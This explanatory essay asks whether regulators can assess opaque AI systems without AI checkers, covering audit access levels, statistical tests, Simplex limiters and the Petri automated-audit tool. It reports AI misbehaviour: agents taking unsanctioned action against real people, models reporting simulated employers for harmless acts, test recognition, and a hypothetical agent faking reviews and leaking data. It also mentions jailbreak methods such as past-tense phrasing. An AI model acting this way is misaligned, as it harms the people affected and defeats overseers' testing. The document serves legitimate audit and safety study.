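# Whether a Regulator Can Assess an Opaque AI System Without Another AI Doing the Checking

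## What it means to check an AI system nobody can read

An AI system is opaque when nobody, including its makers, can tell from reading its parts how it will behave. Many of the systems that now steer cars, sort job applications and write software are opaque, and public authorities have to decide whether to allow them. A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand evidence about a system and to restrict its use. Opacity makes a regulator's work harder. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, cites several federal authorities that found it hard to tell whether "black box" systems were fair and lawful.

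Some of the help now offered to regulators comes from AI checkers, which are learned models that write tests for another AI system, investigate it, or score its answers. A checker is usually as opaque as the system it checks, so a regulator that relies on one has two systems it cannot read. Whether the regulator can do without a checker depends a good deal on the system being assessed.

A learned component in a car may look at camera images and trigger the brakes when something is in the road. It has one job, and testers can check on a track whether the car stops in time. A tool that screens job applicants also has one job, but each of its scores can look reasonable even when the pattern across thousands of applicants does not. Amazon tested a CV-screening model it had built and found that it systematically disadvantaged women, according to Cofone and Strandburg's *Algorithmic Opacity as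 a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026). A general-purpose model that acts as an agent is harder to check than either. It receives a goal in plain language, then writes code, sends messages or spends money over many steps with little supervision. Nobody can list in advance everything it will do, and two experts may disagree about whether it did the job well.

### Why the workings are unreadable

An ordinary program follows instructions that somebody wrote. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of a food-delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. If the tip goes missing, another programmer can find the line of code responsible.

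A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons instead of lines of written instructions. Each neuron takes the numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a separate number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ), where f is a fixed, simple function. Developers do not choose the weights one by one. They repeatedly run examples through the network, measure how wrong the outputs are, and let an algorithm adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the number of these learned values in general-purpose models in the billions or trillions.

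An engineer with the weights can print every number and follow every multiplication, but cannot work out from them whether, for example, a car will brake for a child in a raincoat. One reason, according to the same report, is that a network spreads each piece of information over many neurons, so researchers struggle to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour.

The network may also have learned a rule that nobody intended. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the politics of AI governance, mentions image models that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. A brake component could likewise depend on daylight or dry asphalt, and nobody could tell this from a printout of its weights.

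An AI system can be unreadable because it has too many weights and connections for a person to go through, which *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls opacity in practice. The paper distinguishes this from opacity in principle, which arises because the system set part of its own program, and people may not know which elements came from them and which from the data. Faster reading would help with the first kind of opacity but perhaps not the second. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that researchers also do not understand how a network learned what it learned. If that is right, a regulator with complete records of the training would still be unable to predict the finished system.

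Nobody can yet read a whole model, but researchers are getting better at reading parts of one. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company's researchers publish their attempts to understand models from the inside, says of them that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Yet Amodei reports that the company found over 30 million features, patterns of activity that match a concept a person would recognise, in one medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. Labour is a large part of the difficulty. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's account of following a model's steps from input to output, reports that a person needed a few hours to understand those steps, even for a prompt of some tens of words.

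### What the developer could show and does not

Secrecy is a separate obstacle. Developers know what data they used, which safety problems they encountered and how the model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* treats this secrecy separately from gaps in scientific understanding. It acknowledges that developers have legitimate reasons for withholding information, including intellectual property and security, but notes that doing so can also hide training on unlicensed material. A regulator with the right powers can order developers to disclose what they know, but an order cannot produce an explanation that the developers themselves don't have.

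Cofone and Strandburg, both law professors, warn against taking claims of technical opacity at face value. They point out that the organisation making the decisions chose the algorithm, and that a more explainable one often performs nearly as well. Even the owner of an opaque model can disclose its objectives, the make-up of its training data and its error rates for different groups. An employer could report how often its hiring tool turned away qualified women and qualified men without helping competitors or letting applicants game the tool. If the rates differed widely, the employer would have to explain why and might have to disclose more.

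This argument applies well to the hiring tool but less well to the agent, because nobody has a readable program that does what a general-purpose model does. *Brokerage in the Black Box* seems right to call the opacity of such models intrinsic and not merely a product of secrecy or poor documentation.

An AI system can be assessed even if it is opaque. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity for systematic, independent evaluation against set standards, whether or not anyone can explain the system. The paper gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that the US justice system uses to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS and reported racial bias.

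### Three kinds of access

An evaluator is any person or organisation that tests a system, with or without legal power. How much an evaluator can find out depends on its access to the system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish different kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

Black-box access means being able only to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. She can ask the same question once as a self-described conservative and once as a self-described liberal, and compare the answers. If they differ in substance, she has found the fault. If they match, she has some evidence about that question but still knows little about how the chatbot would answer others.

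White-box access lets her examine and alter the model's weights and internal activity. She can try to train a simple classifier, a program that sorts cases into two groups, to tell from that activity which kind of user is writing. Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier can do this, it is stronger evidence against pandering than any set of matching answers, because the model does not seem to hold the information it would need to pander. A single classifier might fail because it is weak, so she would want to try several. She can also retrain the model on a few examples to see whether a harmful ability that the developer suppressed comes back.

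Outside-the-box access covers staff, documents, data and records on how people built the system and how they use it. An evaluator who has the brake component's training images can count how many show snow or darkness. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content earlier checks had missed. The depth of this access varies a lot. A "model card", a short public summary of a model, gives an evaluator far less information than full training and testing records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also want auditors of leading developers to see governance records and interview staff.

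Some arrangements fall in between, such as an interface that lets an evaluator run any procedure on a model but not copy its weights. Researchers still disagree about whether black-box access is ever enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the necessary minimum, while Casper and colleagues ask for more.

### Checkers that a person can read

Much of this work needs a computer but not necessarily an AI checker. An evaluator who compares rejection rates for men and women will use a statistics package whose formulas are written down, and a colleague with the same data can redo the calculation by hand. A rule engine, a program that applies written conditions such as "flag any payment above 10,000 euros that nobody approved", can be inspected just as easily. When one of these tools goes wrong, somebody can find the faulty line, but a learned checker has no such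 line, for the same reason that the system it checks has none. A regulator who uses only tools like these is therefore still working without AI in the relevant sense.

The line between checking with and without another AI is not always clear. Some of the strongest attacks on language models come from search programs that use the target's own weights to find text that makes the model misbehave. The text looks like gibberish, and Casper and colleagues consider it highly improbable that human intuition would find it. But the search program is ordinary code, not a learned model.

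Many tools for looking inside models, however, are learned. Anthropic found its 30 million features using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activity into simpler pieces, and then had an AI system label the pieces in words. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's own neurons can describe its behaviour as compactly as these pieces can. That may let investigators do without the autoencoder. The classifier in the pandering example is also learned, but it answers a single yes-or-no question, and a person can test it on cases with known answers.

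### Five tasks under one name

Checking an AI system involves five tasks: choosing the question and the acceptable risk, producing tests, scoring the results, investigating causes, and issuing an opinion. Whether a regulator can do the work without another AI has a different answer for each task.

Checking a brake component requires deciding how many missed pedestrians to accept in exchange for fewer needless emergency stops. Measurements alone can't settle this, because a more sensitive detector generally misses fewer pedestrians but brakes for more shadows, and someone has to weigh the two. People can do that without AI, and a regulator that left it to a model would be giving away a decision that the law assigns to the regulator. At present, the developer is more likely than a model to make that decision in the regulator's place. The *International AI Safety Report* finds no established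 mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own criteria instead of confirming the ones a company picked.

When producing tests, the range of situations the system can face matters most. Engineers can write out several hundred braking scenarios, and a short script can generate thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. But an agent accepts any text, and small changes of wording can matter. The *International AI Safety Report* describes researchers who got past safeguards by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A person can think of that trick, but a team of people couldn't try every such trick on every kind of request, and doing so is the most obvious use for an AI checker.

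Some tests can also be scored without an AI. A sensor records whether the car stopped short of the dummy, and any statistics package can compute the hiring tool's ratio. But an agent leaves long records of text and actions that somebody has to read. One medical study in the *International AI Safety Report* covered more than 300,000 real interactions with models. At two minutes each, reading them all would take one person 10,000 hours, or between five and six working years. A judge model, which is an AI that scores another system's outputs, would finish far sooner. People can instead read a random sample, which works well for finding common faults but not rare ones.

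People can learn a lot about causes by experiment. If the car failed to brake, engineers can replay the images with the snow edited out and see whether the output changes. They can look for the source of the hiring tool's bias in the past decisions it learned from. Tracing a cause through the inside of a large model is much slower. It takes a few hours for a few dozen words, so nobody is going to trace by hand what an agent did over a whole afternoon. Asking the model for its reasons is unreliable because, as Casper and colleagues note, language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to reflect the reasoning behind them accurately. Some researchers now give part of this work to AI auditors, which plan and carry out an investigation over many steps.

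People must give the final opinion. A ruling on whether a system may go on the market has legal consequences, and an identifiable body must give its reasons and defend them if the developer or an injured person objects. Brundage and colleagues ask that every audit report state its scope, its level of assurance and the reasoning behind its conclusions. But signing the opinion means little if the signatory cannot follow the evidence, so a regulator that needed AI for scoring or for tracing causes must still decide how far to trust the results.

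Experts disagree about how much of the middle stages of this work AI must do, and about what the work can establish. Some hold that people with ordinary software and enough access can assess opaque systems without any AI checker. Others hold that the largest systems involve more tests, records and internal activity than people can examine, so AI has to do part of the checking. A more pessimistic group holds that testing cannot show that an opaque system is safe, whether people or machines do it.

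## The case that people can assess such systems without AI

People who think a regulator can manage without an AI checker argue that the questions it has to answer are about the system's behavior. An employment authority wants to know whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than men, and a vehicle authority wants to know whether a car stops in time. Neither needs to know what happens inside the system to find out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by the computer scientists Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, compares black-box access to crash-testing a car. Having the system's weights as well is like being able to inspect every component of the car, but the crash test already shows how the car behaves in a collision.

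Cen and Alur give such questions an exact form. Call the system f, and let g(f) be a number that describes some aspect of its behaviour. The system complies if g(f) ≤ 0. A regulator that tolerates a gap of at most η between the rates at which a tool selects two groups would use

g(f) = |selection rate of group 1 − selection rate of group 2| − η.

This formula contains no terms for weights or neurons, so the same test works for a one-page scoring formula and for a network with billions of weights. If a developer replaces one with the other, the auditor doesn't need a new test. But someone has to be able to write g down, which is much easier for some systems than for others.

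### Counting outcomes

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a large employer, and its hiring tool selects 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment cases, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign.

The gap might still be luck. If the tool treated men and women alike, the best estimate of their shared selection rate would be 510 out of 2,000, or p = 0.255. Chance alone would then make the two groups' rates differ by a typical amount, called the standard error, of

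√(p(1 − p)(1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = √(0.255 × 0.745 × 0.002) ≈ 0.0195.

Dividing the actual gap of 0.09 by its standard error of 0.0195 gives a z-score of about 4.6. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about four times in a million. A clerk with a pocket calculator could do all of this, and another clerk could check it.

The number of applicants matters as much as the ratio. With 100 men and 100 women and the same selection rates, the impact ratio is still 0.70, but the z-score falls to about 1.5, so chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in seven.

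A high z-score makes luck an unlikely explanation for the gap, but there may be other innocent ones. For example, a larger share of the men may have held a licence that the job requires. The auditor can test this by again using ordinary statistics, this time comparing only applicants who hold the licence, and can ask the employer to justify any gap that remains.

New York City already requires something close to this calculation. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, normally from records of how the tool treated real applicants. Cen and Alur doubt that such an audit needs more than black-box access, because the law concerns outcomes, not how the tool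 reaches them.

The audits' weak point is incomplete data. Auditors are not allowed to guess an applicant's sex or race, so they leave out anyone who didn't provide that information. Employers can also exclude certain periods if they disclose it. A regulator that collected the raw records itself would have fewer of these problems.

Some regulators have assessed such systems themselves. Brookings' *The AI regulatory toolbox* (2023) describes how Australia's competition authority audited the hotel rankings on the travel site Trivago and found that they misled consumers. Even without AI, an audit this intensive requires data scientists and a secure place to run the analysis.

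### An audit as a hypothesis test

When the evidence is thin, a regulator needs more than a z-score to decide what to do. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting hypothesis serves as a legal presumption. If the regulator presumes compliance, the starting hypothesis is that the system complies, written g(f) ≤ 0, and the auditor has to produce enough evidence to reject it. The regulator also limits how often the test may wrongly find a compliant system in violation, for example to 5% of the time. The auditor then looks for the test that catches the most violators within that limit.

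Suppose the law allows a gap of five percentage points. The employer above has a gap of nine, four over the limit. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the excess is about 2.1 standard errors, enough to reject compliance at the 5% level. With 100 in each group, it is about 0.65, and the employer passes. An employer that exceeds the limit is therefore more likely to pass if it hands over fewer records, and Local Law 144 doesn't specify the period that the records must cover.

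Reversing the presumption gives the employer a reason to supply more data, because it counts as non-compliant until it can show otherwise. Suppose a fairer employer's tool selects 30% of men and 29% of women. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the employer can show that its gap is below five points, because the observed gap is almost two standard errors under the limit. With 100 in each group, it can't. But a small firm with a perfectly fair tool may never have enough applicants to show that it complies, so the reversed presumption seems better suited to developers whose systems make decisions about thousands of people.

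In US employment law, a claimant who argues that an employer could have used a less discriminatory model has to prove that such a model exists. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out that claimants generally have less money and expertise than the company they are challenging, and know less about the model.

Stating the hypothesis also exposes a flaw in the New York rules, which require enough data for the audit to be "statistically significant" but do not specify which hypothesis the audit should try to reject. A test can reject its starting hypothesis but cannot confirm it. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair and it is, more data will not produce a significant result, except as a false alarm.

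The method has difficulties. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests on a sound system, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Rare failures also take very many trials to detect. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops tests for an auditor who chooses each new group to examine based on earlier results. The paper treats the auditor's claim that the search will eventually uncover a failure as a hypothesis that evidence can refute. It gives the auditor a budget of m observations, after which the regulator can begin seriously testing that claim. Without such a budget, an auditor who had found nothing could always ask for more time.

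### Documents, interviews and complaints

Statistics on real outcomes become available only after a system has affected people, but auditors can find some problems sooner by reading documents. Around 2017, a formula for ranking posts in Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Cen and Alur recount that the company's data scientists later found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula in 2017 could have asked the company to justify that weighting.

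But documents cannot establish how the finished system behaves, so they cannot replace testing the model itself. As Cen and Alur emphasise, models trained on the same data can still differ in accuracy and fairness.

Complaints and incident reports come from people who have encountered the system in use. Brookings cites a group of YouTube creators who documented that the site appeared to withdraw advertising income from videos with LGBTQ-related words in their titles. A creator acting alone might have blamed bad luck. Most people whom an algorithm treats unfairly can't tell, because they see only their own result, so a lack of complaints about a hiring tool is weak evidence that it is fair. The company's engineers often know more, so Brookings recommends that regulators welcome whistleblowers.

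In 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests leading AI models, used records and interviews to assess how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a much harder question than whether a hiring tool is biased. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time evaluators. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the evaluators neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

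Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on a composite of many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

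The evaluators also had to decide which evidence deserved little weight. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer may finish an experiment's code in an afternoon and still wait weeks for the training run.

Anthropic gave METR free tokens to use its models, and METR used them mostly for data analysis. But METR's staff weighed the evidence themselves, and they did not all reach the same conclusion. The assessment is a good example of human judgement about a developer, though it concerned the pace of research and did not test whether any particular model was safe.

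METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outside readers cannot check it. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had seen this evidence, so the redactions weakened the public's ability to verify the conclusion more than METR's ability to reach it.

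Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR could not require the check, but a regulator with the right legal powers could have.

METR has also shown that people can find fault with a developer's safety case by reading it closely. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey whose sample size, questions and framing made it poor evidence of the overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

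### A limiter that a person can read

Engineers can also avoid assessing an opaque component by putting something simple around it and assessing that instead. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this approach, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) explains it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

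*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an architecture with three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe. A simple safe controller stands by, though it can often do little more than stop the system. A monitor watches the system and switches control to the safe controller when danger is near.

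In a car, the monitor could use school physics. A car travelling at speed v, with brakes that take t seconds to respond and then slow it at a rate a, needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, d is 10 + 33, or about 43 metres. If the radar detects an obstacle nearer than that plus a safety margin, the monitor overrides the neural network and applies the brakes. A regulator can check the formula by hand, and can test the radar and the brakes on a track. It doesn't have to work out why the neural network was still accelerating.

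*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller only has to be simple, verified, and able to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so it doesn't need to drive well. The main controller can be completely opaque. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) mentions recent versions of Simplex that assume nothing about the controllers' internal design.

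This approach is established in engineering, and *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, traces its use in flight control and spacecraft. It also cites an assessment in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects physics-based models, rather than learned ones, in roles that matter for nuclear safety.

The limiter may be the most attractive of these methods for a regulator, because it can prevent harm, while statistics and complaints can only record it. But it works only under certain conditions. The monitor needs reliable measurements, and if the car's only estimate of distance comes from another neural network, the regulator still has to assess an opaque system. There must also be a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually brake, but a hiring tool has no equivalent, since rejecting everybody and accepting everybody are both bad outcomes. Finally, engineers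 have to design the switching rule separately for each use, so they must know what they are trying to prevent.

### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues give five reasons against relying on outputs alone. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, answered each of them in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She thinks an audit should find out whether a system is causing meaningful harm, and that even the programmers don't really understand their algorithms.

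Casper and colleagues begin by arguing that nobody can try every possible input, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) or backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). O'Neil replies that she doesn't guess, because she uses all the historical data she can get and so sees how the system treated actual people. This is a good answer for a hiring tool that has already scored thousands of applicants. But a backdoor that nobody has used yet will have left no trace in the records, and a system that hasn't been released has no records.

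Critics also object that black-box access prevents evaluators from studying a system's parts separately. O'Neil accepts this but doesn't consider it a flaw, because an auditor has to decide whether something is going wrong, not where. An audit succeeds if it shows that an algorithm treats Black patients badly. She is right about enforcement, since a regulator can order a company to stop without telling its engineers which part to change. The parts matter more when the regulator must predict what will happen under new conditions. For example, a chatbot may refuse dangerous requests only because a separate filter blocks them. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the regulator needs to know how the model behaves without the filter, because anyone will be able to run it that way.

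The most serious disagreement is over misleading results. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases alone. O'Neil says she doesn't care about the reasoning as long as the system *consistently* passes, preferably on a battery of tests. That answers the first worry, at least where the law concerns outcomes, but it answers the second only if the developer can't predict or select the test cases. Records of real decisions help with this if the regulator chooses which ones to examine.

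Both sides agree that black-box explanations of a system's decisions are often unreliable. Casper and colleagues want white-box tools that might produce better ones, while O'Neil thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense and would give up on them. A regulator may not be able to do that. US lenders, for example, must give reasons when they refuse credit, and Brookings reports that the consumer finance regulator applies this duty to algorithms too. An outcome test can show that a lender treats two groups alike, but not whether the reason it gave one customer was true.

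Casper and colleagues also argue that black-box audits offer little help with repairs. Developers can train a system on the examples it failed, but this may leave the underlying fault in place. O'Neil answers that auditors who also made repairs would have a conflict of interest, because they would gain from finding problems, especially fixable ones. This is a strong reason to keep the two jobs separate, but the regulator still has to decide whether a repair worked. It should test the system on new cases, since the developer may have trained it on the old ones.

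Much of the dispute arises because the two sides have different systems in mind. O'Neil writes about algorithms that have already made decisions about identifiable groups of people. Casper and colleagues worry most about large generative models, and point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. O'Neil's method assumes that the system will treat future cases much as it treated past ones. That is reasonable for a hiring tool that receives similar CVs every year, and an auditor can check it again the following year. It is much less reasonable for a chatbot when some of its users are looking for inputs that nobody has tried.

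### Harms that nobody can list beforehand

The case for doing without AI is weakest for open-ended systems. Cen and Alur's definition of compliance can cover them on paper. A regulator concerned with the worst a system might do could set

g(f) = max ℓ(f(x), x) − η,

where ℓ measures the harm done by the output f(x), η is the most harm the regulator will accept, and the maximum runs over every input x in some set. For a brake component, the set might be several hundred track scenarios, and ℓ the speed at which the car hits the dummy. For an agent, the set contains every instruction that anyone might type, and no sensor can measure ℓ.

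Suppose a shop tells an agent to increase sales. The agent might invent customer reviews, send one customer's details to another, or promise refunds that the shop can't afford. An auditor can write a test for each of these harms once somebody has thought of it, but the next task may bring different ones. Past records are less helpful than with the hiring tool because the agent's work varies so much between users. Lorica (2026) observes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even METR's evidence about Anthropic came largely from tasks with clear answers.

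A readable limiter can cap the agent's payments, but it can't easily detect a dishonest review. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes this distinction for agents that manage cloud computing systems. Limiters usually enforce formal constraints on a system's state, but an agent's proposed change may be a mistake because of what it means. The paper's own checks for such mistakes offer only probabilistic assurance.

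A regulator could narrow what the agent may do. If it can only answer questions about deliveries and issue refunds of up to 50 euros, people can list most of the ways it might cause harm and test for them with the methods they use on a hiring tool. But limiting a general-purpose agent this way would remove most of what makes it worth buying.

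## The case that AI has to do part of the checking

If a regulator allows general-purpose agents on the market without restricting what they can do, somebody has to look for faults across more tasks than anyone can list. Some people think this is impossible without AI. In *AI auditing AI*, Alan Shark of George Mason University writes that models are now too complex, too fast and too embedded in decisions for manual oversight to keep pace.

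The argument has four premises: general-purpose systems behave in too many ways to list, agents produce records too long for people to read, new versions arrive faster than people can test them, and some outputs require expertise the testers lack. Even if all four are true, they concern only producing tests, scoring results and investigating causes. They are not reasons to let AI decide how much risk is acceptable or issue the final opinion.

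### Too many behaviours to list

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI models test another model. The company said that the volume and complexity of possible behaviours far exceeded what researchers could test by hand.

People do fail to anticipate important behaviours. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reconstructs a safety incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Standard tests did not measure most of the behaviours behind the incident, and safety researchers had not singled them out as especially worrying. The paper reproduces the behaviours in scenarios built by hand, but this took a lot of work and was possible only because the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

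In 2026, during a routine test of hacking ability, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, unexpectedly found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

AI checkers mostly save people time in testing for behaviours they have already thought of, rather than helping them think of new ones. The automated method in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* needs a description of each behaviour before it can start, and Petri needs scenarios, which people normally write. So this premise supports using AI to turn ideas into tests, but it gives much less reason to expect AI to supply the ideas.

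### Records too long to read

The premise that people cannot read all the records is true of those a popular agent leaves in ordinary use, but it looks false for a single audit of a few hundred transcripts. A standard Petri audit in January 2026 produced 362 transcripts for each model. At 20 minutes per transcript, that is about 120 hours of reading, which a team of five could finish in a week.

Suppose an agent has left 100,000 records, and 100 of them contain a serious fault. If people read 300 at random, they have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of seeing even one faulty record. Now suppose a judge model reads everything, catches 80 of the 100 faults and wrongly flags 1% of the sound records. People then have 1,079 flagged records to read, 80 of which are faulty. A random sample of the same size would contain about one faulty record on average.

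Some audit firms already use AI tools to assess complete sets of journal entries, according to a speech at the *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025) of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), cautions in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) that such tools may cover every item but give less conclusive evidence about each one than traditional audit work would.

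The same goes for judge models. In the example above, 999 of the 1,079 flags were wrong, so a flag is a good reason to read the record but not to conclude that the agent did what it was flagged for. AISI has built a tool called Transect on roughly this principle. It helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose what to investigate closely, and check their interpretation against the transcript.

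### New versions arriving faster than people can test them

In late 2025, AISI tested four models for a tendency to sabotage safety research. Five months later, its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covered four newer ones. Holding the test conversations by hand would be slow. Petri's default audit has more than 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each, according to the tool's current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. A person who spent two minutes on each turn could need 170 hours for each model, while Petri typically takes a few hours.

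But testers are short of time partly because the law lets developers choose when to release a new version. A regulator with the power to delay the release could give its testers longer, so the premise that time is short applies mainly to evaluators who have to work to a developer's timetable.

Fast tests are also less useful if nobody can compare the results. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that Petri's auditor model, by default, invents a new simulated environment on each run. If a new model version scores worse than the old one, the difference may come from the model or from the test. To find out which, a regulator would have to hold the environment fixed or average over many runs.

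### Work beyond the tester's expertise

The evidence for this premise is thinner. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a flaw in a genetics task used to test AI agents. The task asked for all the genes whose activity differed significantly, but the program that produced the official answer dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five AI models that audited the task flagged this discrepancy. The expert reviewers missed it, probably because the program's author knew of a sound scientific reason for dropping the samples. On a different task, the experts made the opposite mistake by adding an arguably unnecessary rule about number formats.

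So AI auditors can notice things that experts overlook. But these experts could easily confirm the problem once somebody pointed to the missing samples. They seem to have overlooked it because they were too familiar with the program. Supporting the premise would take a harder case, in which no available person could judge the output even after an AI had explained the fault. Nobody could then review the AI's judgement either, so the regulator would have to trust it. Before accepting that, the regulator should at least try to hire a specialist.

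### How an automated audit works

A Petri audit starts when a person writes a scenario in ordinary language, which may be as short as a paragraph. One built-in scenario concerns flattery of a user who is having a manic episode. From the scenario, an auditor model invents the user and drafts a system prompt, which gives standing instructions to the model under test (Petri calls this model the target).

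The auditor model then converses with the target. If the target is acting as an agent, the auditor also simulates the software around it. For example, when the target searches an inbox, the auditor invents the emails that the search returns.

If the target refuses, or remarks that this looks like a test, the auditor can also rewind to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. Rewinding helps the auditor find faults, but it complicates measuring how often they occur. Suppose the target refuses on three branches of a conversation and complies on the fourth. Its compliance rate is 100% if the evaluator counts only the last branch, and 25% if she averages over all four. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore measure compliance separately on the last branch, on any branch and on average across branches.

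After the conversation, a judge model scores the transcript. Meridian Labs lists 38 built-in dimensions, including sycophancy and concerning behaviour. The judge scores each one from 1 to 10 and writes a justification that cites particular messages. People use the scores to choose which transcripts to read. Anthropic found Petri most valuable when researchers combined the scores with careful reading.

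### Petri from its release to Meridian Labs

Anthropic's pilot in October 2025 ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. The company called the results "very provisional", because the scenarios could not explore many unusual cases and the AI auditors had limits. Models sometimes behaved strangely, trying to report their simulated employers for harmless acts such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water in the ocean. The researchers changed one feature of the scenario at a time and found that models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, or when the simulated company's leaders were not involved.

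Version 2 followed in January. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), it added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181. Two auditor models each ran all of them, and three judge models scored every transcript.

The main improvement was to reduce test recognition, a system's ability to tell that it is being tested and behave differently. Another model now checked the auditor's messages for realism and sent implausible ones back to be rewritten before the target saw them. Together with more realistic scenarios, this cut the Claude models' rate of test recognition by a median of 47%. But the opportunities to misbehave also became less obvious, and some targets missed them, so a model could score better just because it was less observant.

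In March 2026, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code (*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*). This raised the "realism win rate", a measure of how hard audits are to distinguish from real use, from 4.6% to 32.8%. Version 3 went further with an add-on called Dish, which runs the target inside the software that surrounds it in real use.

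Version 3 of Petri came out in May, when Anthropic also handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people would see its results as neutral. Meridian now develops it with AISI's Red Team. But the example commands in the documentation still use Anthropic's models as auditor and judge, so a new owner does not by itself make an audit independent.

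*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts each audit from the transcript of an actual session, because scenarios that auditors invent from scratch tend to be contrived.

### How AISI uses Petri

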